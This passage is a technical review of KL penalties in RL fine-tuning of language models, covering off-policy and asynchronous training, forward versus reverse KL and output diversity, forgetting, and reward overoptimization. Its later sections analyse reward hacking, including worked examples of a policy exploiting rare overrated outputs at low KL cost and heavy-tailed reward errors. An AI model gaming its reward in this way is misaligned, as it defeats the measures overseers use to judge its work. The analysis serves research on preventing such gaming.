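*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) avoids importance weights by minimising the variance of the penalised reward R (the reward minus β·log(π/π_ref)) across the available responses to each prompt. At π_opt, every response to a prompt has the same R, so the variance is zero whichever policy produced the samples, provided that this policy can produce every response the reference can.

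Up to a constant factor, the gradient for each response is its score function multiplied by the difference between its R and the average R for the prompt. The penalty in this gradient is k2 for the whole response. On fresh samples, this gives the usual sequence-level gradient. On older samples, subtracting the average is essential because the score function no longer averages to zero, so the baseline affects the result.

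In a test on a small artificial problem, with samples from the reference instead of the current policy, the ordinary KL-regularised policy gradient without weights failed to reach π_opt, while the new method reached it. The new method is still noisy for long responses because it adds log-ratios over the whole response, but it avoids the much larger noise from multiplying weights. Per-token k2 does not have the same guarantee.

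### Asynchronous training

Large training runs often generate responses and update the policy at the same time, so that neither process has to wait. The responses then come from a policy that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with lags of 5, 10 and 20 on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A program checked the answers. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by response length, with 16 responses per prompt, up to 4,096 tokens per response and β = 0.005. Training lasted up to 350 steps:

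| Penalty | Training at lags of 5, 10 and 20 |
|---|---|
| None | Unstable |
| k1 in the reward | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Unstable |

When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with a lag of 10, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss on every evaluation, as it had with fresh samples.

Of the two stable methods, k1 in the reward penalises reverse KL, includes later tokens and uses token weights, while k3 in the loss penalises forward KL one token at a time without a weight. Both pull the policy towards the reference on average, whereas k1 in the loss does not and k3 in the reward can push the policy away. Stability at these lags therefore required this average pull, but not the later-token terms or an importance weight on the penalty.

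These runs give developers a reason to keep a KL penalty even when a checker makes the reward reliable. Many recipes that drop the penalty limit drift in other ways, such as wider clipping rules or masks for outdated tokens. Shah and colleagues did not compare the penalty with those methods. They also tested only one value of β on Countdown, so a weaker penalty might have been enough.

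## Forward and reverse KL and the diversity of outputs

Most of the penalties in the previous sections use either reverse or forward KL to keep the policy close to the reference. Many researchers expect this choice to determine how varied the policy's responses remain. They blame reverse KL when a policy settles on one way of answering, and recommend forward KL instead.

### The common argument

The argument starts from the textbook example of fitting a single bell curve to a target distribution with two separate peaks. The curve that minimizes reverse KL sits on one peak and avoids the gap between them. Forward KL is very large if the curve misses either peak, so the curve that minimizes it stretches over both. Reverse KL is therefore called mode-seeking, and forward KL is called mass-covering.

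In RLHF, the peaks correspond to the different kinds of response the reference produces. The usual penalty is a reverse KL to the reference, so it should push the policy towards one kind of response. A forward KL penalty should make the policy keep them all.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues dispute each of these steps in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The textbook picture depends on fitting a bell curve to a target it cannot match. When they fitted a flexible distribution, with a separate probability for each outcome, either direction of KL reproduced both of the target's peaks. A large language model is closer to the flexible distribution than to a bell curve.

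Minimising the reverse KL penalty alone would preserve all the reference's variety, because the penalty is zero only when the policy equals the reference. The reward causes the narrowing. The penalised objective moves the policy towards π_opt, which depends on the reward, the reference and β. If nearly all of π_opt's probability is on one kind of response, a perfectly trained policy will almost always produce that kind. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore regard lost diversity as a natural result of optimising the objective correctly.

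However, their analysis describes the optimal policy. Real training stops before reaching it, and a language model cannot represent every distribution exactly, so the textbook account may still describe part of what happens during training.

### The target under a forward penalty

If a forward penalty also has a target, that target shows what the penalty would preserve. For one prompt, the objective is

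Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π_ref(y)·log(π_ref(y)/π(y)).

As before, we add a Lagrange multiplier λ and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) − λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)).

If the reference can produce a response with the highest reward, λ must be larger than that reward, and exactly one such value makes the probabilities sum to one. There is usually no simple formula for λ, but with two responses it solves a quadratic equation. Take the earlier example, in which the reference gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and their rewards are 0 and 1. Then

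λ² − (1 + β)·λ + 0.9·β = 0.

At β = 0.1, λ is about 1.011, so A keeps 0.09/1.011, or 8.9%. Under the reverse penalty, A keeps only 0.04%. The table shows A's share at other values of β:

| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 8.9% |
| 0.01 | Practically 0 | 0.9% |

The forward penalty preserves less of A than the reverse penalty at high β, but far more at low β. This is because, as β shrinks, A's share falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty but exponentially under the reverse penalty.

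The forward KL penalty keeps some probability on whatever the reference produces, including its mistakes. This is harmful if A is a wrong answer to a maths problem, because the policy is then wrong 8.9% of the time, but useful if A is a good summary that the reward model scores too low, because the policy keeps producing it.

The forward penalty also places no direct limit on responses that the reference never produces. Suppose the reference always answers A and the rewards are unchanged. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the forward penalty answers B 90% of the time, while a reverse penalty would rule out B. Real models give every response some probability, so this exact case does not arise, but a forward penalty is still a weaker guard against text that is very unlikely under the reference.

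GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, maximising reward under a forward KL penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. The reward term still averages over the policy's own samples, so we cannot assume that the whole procedure is mass-covering just because the penalty is.

### Equal and nearly equal rewards

With a checker, all correct answers normally earn the same reward. The forward target then keeps the reference's proportions among them, just as the exponential one does, because r is the only other quantity in its formula that varies between responses. Suppose the reference gives correct answers X and Y probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.5. At β = 0.1, the results are:

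| | X | Y | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Reverse penalty | 80% | 20% | 0.005% |
| Forward penalty | 76% | 19% | 4.8% |

X is four times as likely as Y in every row. Changing β alters the share of wrong answers but not this ratio. If the reference strongly prefers one solution, neither direction of KL will correct that.

A learned reward model creates a different problem, because it rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. Under the reverse penalty, the ratio between two responses is

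π_opt(y₁)/π_opt(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂))·exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.01 in reward multiplies the ratio by e^10, or about 22,000. A reward model's scores for two equally good summaries could easily differ by that much. If the reference gives the two summaries equal probability and produces nothing else, the ratio under the forward penalty is only about 20. The forward penalty therefore softens the effect of small reward differences, but the higher-scoring summary still gets 95% of the probability.

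The reverse formula also gives the β at which two unequal responses become equally likely:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁))/(log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)).

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on an artificial problem with 100 possible outputs. One good region had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference, and another had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts that the policy's preference switches at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In their runs, it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

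This supports the formula well, but "designed to mode collapse" is too strong as a general description. The target is narrow when β is small compared with the differences in reward, or when equally good answers have very unequal probabilities under the reference. If a checker accepts five solutions that the reference produces about equally often, the target includes all five at any β.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

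Since the target decides diversity, GX-Chen and colleagues change the target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a reward threshold for a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one most likely under the reference, called the anchor z. It leaves the rewards of other responses below the threshold alone and replaces the reward of each good response with

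r(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

A good response gets a larger bonus the rarer it is under the reference. In the example above, X is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while Y's reward rises to 1 + 0.1·log 4, or about 1.14. When we put these rewards into the exponential formula, π_ref(y) cancels and every good response gets the same weight, so X and Y each get half the probability.

The bonus balances X and Y exactly under a reverse penalty but not under a forward one. Under an exact forward penalty, the same rewards would give X a probability of about 26% and Y about 70%. GX-Chen and colleagues also describe a version that gives each good response the anchor's reward and reference probability. This version is equivalent to the bonus under a reverse penalty, and it would also balance X and Y under a forward one.

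In the first test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random, and either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. In all but one run of ordinary training, the model ended up giving a single answer, mostly 1, which the initial model already preferred. In many runs with MARA, it chose the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format.

The target keeps the reference's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it cannot explain why some ordinary runs settled on the number that the reference preferred less. Chance drift during training is a more likely cause when β is small. Dang and colleagues proved that this kind of drift occurs in training without a penalty.

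A second experiment used a learned reward model, which makes it more relevant to RLHF. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 real user prompts and tested it on prompts that invite varied answers. A different reward model scored the results, and the researchers counted the distinct answers among ten samples. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other responses as its baseline:

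| Method | Score from the second reward model | Distinct answers | Phrase variety | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.413 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.497 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.514 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.543 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.568 | 0.193 |

MARA did better than the ordinary methods on the second model's score and on phrase variety. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so the reverse version's lead could easily be noise, while the forward version's lead over RLOO is about two standard errors. Every method reduced variety of meaning below that of the initial model. The comparison did not include a forward penalty without MARA, so we can't tell how much of the forward version's advantage came from the direction of KL.

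MARA also helped slightly in drug design, where a model proposes molecules and a program scores their binding and ease of synthesis. With 10,000 scoring calls, it found 6,834 molecules above the reward threshold on one task, compared with 6,569 for the standard algorithm. It did not make the molecules more structurally diverse.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different change to the reward. It traces collapse to the practice of maximising average reward and argues that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy gives it. If the code treats the result as a fixed number, the gradient becomes

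E[(r(y)/π(y))·∇log π(y)] = Σ r(y)·∇log π(y).

This gradient leads to a policy that produces each outcome in proportion to its reward, so equally correct answers become equally likely regardless of their probabilities under the reference policy. Adding a KL penalty moves the policy partway back toward the reference. The gradient is noisy because an outcome with a probability of 0.001 has its reward multiplied by 1,000 when it appears.

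### Experiments that favour forward KL

The strongest results supporting the common argument come from *The Choice of Divergence*, where Li and colleagues trained models on SQL queries and maths, with programs checking the answers. Before training, their method, DPH-RL, samples eight responses to each training prompt from the initial model and sets aside the prompts that the model solves at least six times (seven for Qwen models). It then samples one more response to each of these prompts and keeps only the prompts answered correctly in the set.

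On the harder prompts, the policy learns from the reward with no penalty. On the solved prompts, it gets no reward and learns only to stay close to the initial model on the stored correct responses. With forward KL, this means raising the log-probability of those responses, which is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The training code does not need to run a reference model.

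Li and colleagues also tried the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares both distributions with their average m:

JS = ½·KL(π‖m) + ½·KL(π_ref‖m), with m = (π + π_ref)/2.

Let u be π/π_ref for a stored response. The forward loss multiplies the response's score function by −1 for every u, so it keeps raising the response's probability even after the policy gives it more often than the reference did. The JS loss multiplies the score function by ½·u·log(2u/(1 + u)). This factor is zero when u is 1, so the JS loss stops raising the probability once the policy matches the reference. The factor is only −0.02 when u is 0.01, so the JS loss does little to restore a response that the policy now gives far less often than the reference did.

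For SQL, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the BIRD dataset and tested it on BIRD and on Spider, a set of queries from other databases. *Greedy* accuracy uses the single answer that results from always taking the most likely token:

| Method | BIRD greedy | BIRD pass@16 | Spider greedy | Spider pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
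| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

Forward and reverse KL were almost equal on BIRD, but on Spider forward KL's pass@16 was 5.1 points higher. All the trained models in the table still had lower pass@16 than the initial model. With OmniSQL-32B, a larger model that specialises in SQL, DPH-RL did raise pass@16 on BIRD above the initial model's 79.8%, to 80.8% with forward KL and 81.9% with JS.

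On maths, the benefits were clearer for pass@k than for accuracy. These are averages over seven benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64:

| Method | Llama accuracy | Llama pass@k | Qwen accuracy | Qwen pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 20.0% | 55.1% | 22.3% | 65.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 20.9% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 67.7% |
| Reverse KL | 20.1% | 49.6% | 40.6% | 68.0% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 21.3% | 54.4% | 41.4% | 70.4% |
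| DPH-RL, JS | 22.1% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 70.7% |

The Qwen model here is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Forward KL raised its pass@k by 2.7 points over GRPO without changing its accuracy, while JS improved both.

These comparisons change more than the direction of KL. The reverse-KL runs applied both the reward and the penalty to every prompt and measured the penalty on the policy's own samples, while DPH-RL removed the reward from solved prompts and measured the penalty on stored responses. Li and colleagues say that their reverse-KL runs follow the standard GRPO implementation, which normally differentiates k3 and so accidentally applies a forward-KL penalty. If their runs did this too, both sides of the comparison used forward KL.

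Their tests of α-divergences, a family that runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1, are better controlled. All of these runs used the stored responses and a coefficient of 0.01:

| Divergence | BIRD pass@16 | Spider pass@16 | Pull at u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 69.1% | 80.1% | 0.29 |
| α = 0.5 | 69.8% | 82.5% | 0.43 |
| α = 0.8 | 70.4% | 83.6% | 0.66 |
| Forward KL | 71.6% | 85.7% | 1 |

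Pass@16 rises steadily as the divergence moves towards forward KL. But the last column, calculated from the formula for each divergence, shows that the pull on a response whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value also rises. The improvement may therefore come from a stronger penalty, and ruling this out would require tuning the coefficient for each α.

The number of prompts the divergence covers also matters. When Li and colleagues applied the JS loss to the whole training set alongside the reward, pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6%, above the initial model, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO. Restricting the loss to prompts the model had solved in all eight attempts gave a pass@16 of 73.5% and greedy accuracy of 61.4%. They recommend this stricter rule, although it covered only 8% of the data.

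In another test, they built a model that wrote SQL in five recognisable styles and sampled 32 answers to each question after training. GRPO with reverse KL left mostly one style, while forward KL preserved more. This collapse must have come from how training proceeded, because the exact solution to the reverse-KL objective would have kept every reasonably accurate style. With a checker and a small β, a style's share under π_opt is proportional to its share under the reference times its accuracy. Two equally common styles with accuracies of 75% and 60% would therefore end up with shares of 56% and 44%.

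### Different procedures under one name

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also recommend forward KL, but to a different target. Their method, DMPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, as GRPO does, and gives each response a desired share of the group:

p_i = exp(r_i/α)/Σ exp(r_j/α).

α is a temperature, and a lower value concentrates the shares on the best responses. DMPO then calculates the policy's shares q_i from each response's average log-probability per token, and adds the mean of (p_i − q_i)² to the GRPO loss. This squared error replaces the forward KL, whose gradient can become very large when q_i is close to zero.

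The reference policy does not appear in p_i, so DMPO pushes equally rewarded responses towards equal shares regardless of how likely they are under the reference policy. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens makes this push weaker than it looks. Two 100-token responses with average log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.3 have shares of 52% and 48%, although the first is about 22,000 times as likely as the second.

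The DMPO paper compares the method with GRPO on hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, where a program can measure how close a solution is to the best one known. Average quality was 43.9% with DMPO and 40.1% with GRPO on text problems, and 43.1% and 38.4% on problems with images. The paper also reports gains of 2.0% on maths. These results show that the extra loss helps the policy find better solutions, but solution quality is only indirect evidence of diversity.

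*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes GRPO's collapse to reverse KL being mode-seeking, but its derivation also supports GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation. The paper treats GRPO as minimizing reverse KL to a reward-weighted distribution at zero temperature, where only the highest-reward response has any probability. Minimizing forward KL to that distribution would produce the same collapse.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports the opposite result. Its method, FRPO, adds the log-ratios of later tokens to each token's credit. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a maths checker, reverse KL worked better than forward KL. With k3, the average pass@16 over six benchmarks was 52.4% for reverse KL and 47.8% for forward KL, though forward KL was ahead on the 2025 AIME. The paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for maths.

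A simpler reason may be that the ablation did not test a forward penalty, which would be the case if it used the formulas in the paper's appendix. The appendix analyses forward estimators for samples from the reference, but FRPO samples only from the policy. Take a policy that gives two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a reference that gives each 0.5. The forward KL is 0.223. Averaged over the policy's samples, the appendix's forward k1 gives −0.193, which is minus the reverse KL, so subtracting it as a penalty would reward the policy for moving away from the reference. Its forward k3 gives 0.167 and mainly penalises responses that have become more common, so it is not mass-covering either. The main text also gives a version of forward k3 that is correct for policy samples.

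The name "forward KL" therefore covers several procedures:

| Procedure | Source of the samples | What the policy moves towards | Prompts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact forward penalty | The reference | Everything the reference produces | All |
| DPH-RL | The initial model, before training | Its correct responses | Those it already solves |
| DMPO | The current policy | Reward-weighted shares within a group | All |
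| FRPO's forward ablation | The current policy | The reference, if the estimator suits policy samples | All |

These differences remove most of the apparent conflict. GX-Chen and colleagues show that an exact forward penalty preserves wrong answers and cannot rebalance correct ones. DPH-RL avoids preserving wrong answers by storing only correct responses, but it does not rebalance them, because the stored responses follow the initial model's proportions.

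On the solved prompts, DPH-RL with forward KL has the same optimal policy as a reverse penalty with a very small β, namely the initial model restricted to its correct answers. The two methods would be equally diverse if they both reached it, so DPH-RL's advantage must come from what happens during training. Once a policy has stopped producing a correct answer, a penalty measured on the policy's own samples can no longer restore it, but a penalty measured on a stored copy of the answer can. DMPO lacks this advantage because its groups come from the current policy.

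This explanation still needs a direct test. Researchers could vary only the direction of KL, keeping the same stored responses and split between prompts and matching the strength of the regularization. They could also sample from the policy for both directions, using importance weights for forward KL.

### Evidence from preference training

Concern about diversity began before RLVR. GX-Chen and colleagues cite *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that reinforcement learning after pretraining improves quality but reduces diversity. A small β with a learned reward model would also reduce diversity, so the reduction does not show that reverse KL is the cause.

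*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) acted on the common argument by extending DPO to other divergences, a method known as f-DPO. DPO works by solving the formula for the best policy for the reward. With reverse KL, the reward is β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. With forward KL, the formula derived above gives

r(y) = λ − β·π_ref(y)/π(y).

The constant λ cancels when we compare two responses, so the margin between the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l becomes

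m = β·(π_ref(y_l)/π(y_l) − π_ref(y_w)/π(y_w)).

When the policy starts from the reference, raising the preferred response's probability adds at most β to this margin, while lowering the rejected response's probability can add any amount. The policy therefore learns mainly by making rejected responses less likely.

The two versions also require very different changes in probability at the same β. Suppose β is 0.1 and the preferred response keeps its original probability. To reach a margin of 3, where the gradient has become small, the rejected response must become 31 times less likely under forward KL and e^30, or about 10^13, times less likely under reverse KL. A model trained with forward KL could therefore stay more diverse just because it moves less, so a fair comparison should tune β separately for each version or compare models at equal distance from the reference.

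Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep the reverse direction but split the penalty into its two parts. As the first section showed, −KL(π‖π_ref) is the policy's entropy plus the average of log π_ref over its samples. The ordinary penalty gives both parts the coefficient β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own coefficient α:

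E[r(y)] + α·H(π) + β·E[log π_ref(y)].

The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α)·exp(r(y)/α).

This can change the ratio between the probabilities of equally good responses, which β alone cannot. If the reference policy makes one response nine times as likely as another equally good one, setting α to 2β reduces that to three times. Slocum and colleagues compare α to the temperature often used when sampling tokens, except that α acts on whole responses. Raising α also makes garbled text relatively more likely, so the reward has to be reliable enough to keep such text out.

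When α = 1, the policy matches the distribution of preferences in the population, weighted by the reference. A reward model normally learns scores for which σ(r(A) − r(B)) is the share of people who prefer A to B. Suppose 60% prefer A and the reference treats A and B equally. With α = 1, the policy gives A 60% of the time. With an ordinary KL penalty at β = 0.1, the odds of A over B become 1.5 to the tenth power, so the policy gives A 98% of the time.

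Some sharpening can still be useful. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, human raters disagreed 37% of the time. If the disagreement reflects real differences in taste, the policy should preserve it, but if it comes from careless labelling, favouring the majority removes errors. Their method worked best when α was between the ordinary penalty's value and 1. Adjusting α gives developers more direct control over diversity than choosing the direction of KL does.

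### Why on-policy training can forget less

Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* addresses the finding that on-policy training forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the log-probability of example responses, which is the same as minimising a forward KL from the distribution of the examples. On-policy reinforcement learning with the usual penalty minimises a reverse KL to π_opt. Forward KL is usually labelled mass-covering, so if mass-covering meant remembering, we would expect supervised training to preserve old skills better.

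A possible explanation is that the two methods have different targets. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to cover the examples, which may include none of the model's earlier behavior. In reinforcement learning, the target is the reference policy, changed only as much as the reward justifies.

Suppose the initial model answers a question correctly in three ways, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.001, and is wrong the rest of the time. The human examples all use the third way. A model that fits them perfectly always gives the third answer, so its reverse KL from the initial model is log(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats. If a checker supplies the reward and β is very small, the best policy keeps all three answers in their old proportions and drops the wrong ones. Its reverse KL is log(1/0.801), or 0.22 nats. Both models are always correct, and no model that is always correct can have a smaller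 reverse KL from the initial model than the second.

On-policy training can still forget a lot. Li and colleagues tested their SQL-trained Llama models on maths, a subject absent from that training. These are averages of pass@k over six benchmarks:

| Method | Maths pass@k after SQL training |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 52.4% |
| DAPO, no penalty | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 48.5% |
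| DPH-RL, forward KL | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, JS | 60.2% |

The reverse-KL model did worse than the models without a penalty. The penalty applied only to SQL prompts and did not directly reward any change on maths, so neither the mode-seeking label nor the target explains this result. The experiment did not include a model trained on human-written SQL, so it does not contradict the finding that supervised training usually causes more forgetting.

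DPH-RL with forward KL prevented the loss of old skills by training the model with a supervised objective on responses the initial model had written. Supervised training can therefore preserve old skills too, as long as its examples resemble what the model already does.

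## How far a KL penalty protects against overoptimization

The choice of divergence affects reward hacking as well as diversity. The first large study of overoptimization found that a KL penalty did little more than stopping training early would.

### Gold reward against KL

In that study, Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted well:

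gold reward = d·(a − b·log d).

The initial policy's gold reward is set to zero, and a and b are fitted constants. For proxies of different sizes, a stayed the same and only b changed. Gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, it peaks at 1.79 at a KL of about 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148 nats.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 10 nats for 60,000 samples. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to gain, and later to lose, the same amount of gold reward. KL therefore cannot be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. They add that a small, well-targeted change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

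Most runs in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" had no KL penalty. A separate test varied the penalty coefficient β, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty made gold reward level off sooner, but gold reward at any given KL was the same as without a penalty, so the paper compares the penalty to early stopping. The penalty also raised proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The paper warns that these results could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

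### Is the penalty only early stopping?

The shape of the curve has held up well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 win rates as the gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in KL, though a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data, but Aouad and colleagues later supplied one with their logarithmic law.

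The evidence is less consistent with the claim that gold reward depends only on KL. Reference resets reached a higher gold reward than a fixed reference at the same KL. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which involves no reference. With Pythia 2.8B, the policy overoptimized severely at KL values that did not cause an immediate collapse in the 1B and 6.9B models.

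Training with the entropy bonus also required a much lower learning rate. With Pythia 2.8B, rates above 10^−7 quickly led to overoptimization, while training with a KL penalty was still stable at 10^−6. Since a KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, this suggests that much of the penalty's protection comes from the reference policy's probabilities.

The AlpacaFarm experiments are a more direct test. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, with or without a KL penalty, and the penalty still raised the final win rate by 4 to 9 percentage points across three model sizes. A KL penalty can therefore improve on early stopping alone, at least when β is tuned.

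### When reward errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to prevent overoptimization if the reference policy produces responses with extremely large reward errors often enough. The paper models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies gain almost nothing in true reward.

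One such policy raises the total probability of responses with proxy rewards above a high threshold x to c/x. This increases the average proxy reward by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly (c/x)·log((c/x)/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding x. For a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than x, so the KL divergence approaches zero as x increases.

Suppose that the reference exceeds a reward of x with probability 1/x³, and take c = 10. Compare this with a light tail, where the probability is e^(−x):

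| Threshold x | New probability of exceeding it | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The heavy-tailed policy raises its average proxy reward by about 15 in both rows, although it behaves like the reference policy at least 99% of the time. With the light tail, a gain of about 10 requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, no matter how high the threshold is.

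Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards of sampled text looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, though results for the larger model on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best one in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed better exploits.

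The theorem shows that harmful low-KL policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. It also doesn't apply to bounded rewards, such as the 0 or 1 from a checker. Kwa and colleagues are more worried about controllers that hold KL at a target, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments. They argue that once the proxy reward is very high, a policy with a fixed KL budget gains more by making its exploits more extreme than by keeping its other responses good.

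Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues' gold reward fell, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on quality. For example, if a proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones, the responses with the highest proxy scores will mostly be mediocre ones that it happens to overrate.

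Later theoretical results still depend on how heavy the tails are. The guarantees in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) assume light-tailed noise and leave the heavy-tailed case open. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more strongly. It proves that proxy reward is bounded at a fixed Rényi divergence for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones. This limits how much proxy reward an exploit can yield but does not guarantee any gain in true reward.

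### A rare exploit under three penalties

Heavy tails are an extreme case, but KL can be weak against an ordinary exploit too. Suppose that the reference produces some overrated output once in a million responses, and that the policy raises its probability to 1%, scaling down everything else in proportion. The reverse KL is

0.01·log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082 nats.

The forward KL is only about 0.010 nats, because it weights the exploit's log-ratio by one in a million. The *chi-squared divergence* squares the probability ratio instead of taking its logarithm:

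χ² = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1.

Here it is about 100, almost all of it from 0.01²/0.000001.

These numbers have different scales, so it helps to compare the exploit with a useful change, such as raising the probability of a good answer from 10% to 90%. The last column shows how often the best policy would use the exploit if β were 0.1, the exploit had a proxy reward of 1 and everything else had a reward of 0:

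| Penalty | Exploit raised to 1% | Good answer raised from 10% to 90% | Exploit's share under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.082 | 1.76 | 2.2% |
| Forward KL | 0.010 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Chi-squared | 100 | 7.1 | 0.0006% |

Reverse KL penalizes the useful change 21 times as much as the exploit, and forward KL penalizes it about 175 times as much. Chi-squared penalizes the exploit 14 times as much as the useful change. So although forward KL can help preserve diversity, it barely discourages this exploit. GRPO's usual k3 loss has the same weakness because it has the same gradient as forward KL.

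Reverse KL also allows a lot of exploitation at the distances typical of RLHF. Under Ziegler and colleagues' KL targets, a policy that diverged from the reference only by using the one-in-a-million exploit more often could use it in about 48% of responses at 6 nats and 76% at 10 nats. This assumes that the policy finds the exploit during training.

### What chi-squared penalties guarantee

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that chi-squared is the right measure because it determines how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Write e(y) for the reward model's error on a response. Its average size under the policy is the average of (π/π_ref)·|e| under the reference, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

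average |e| under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error under π_ref).

If the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.2 when χ² is 3 and at most about 1 when χ² is 100.

χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing β·log(π/π_ref) with β·(π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)), which corresponds to penalizing chi-squared and KL divergence together. The KL part is needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy can make a response at most about 11 times as likely as under the reference, up to a constant factor. With KL alone, the limit is about 22,000 times.

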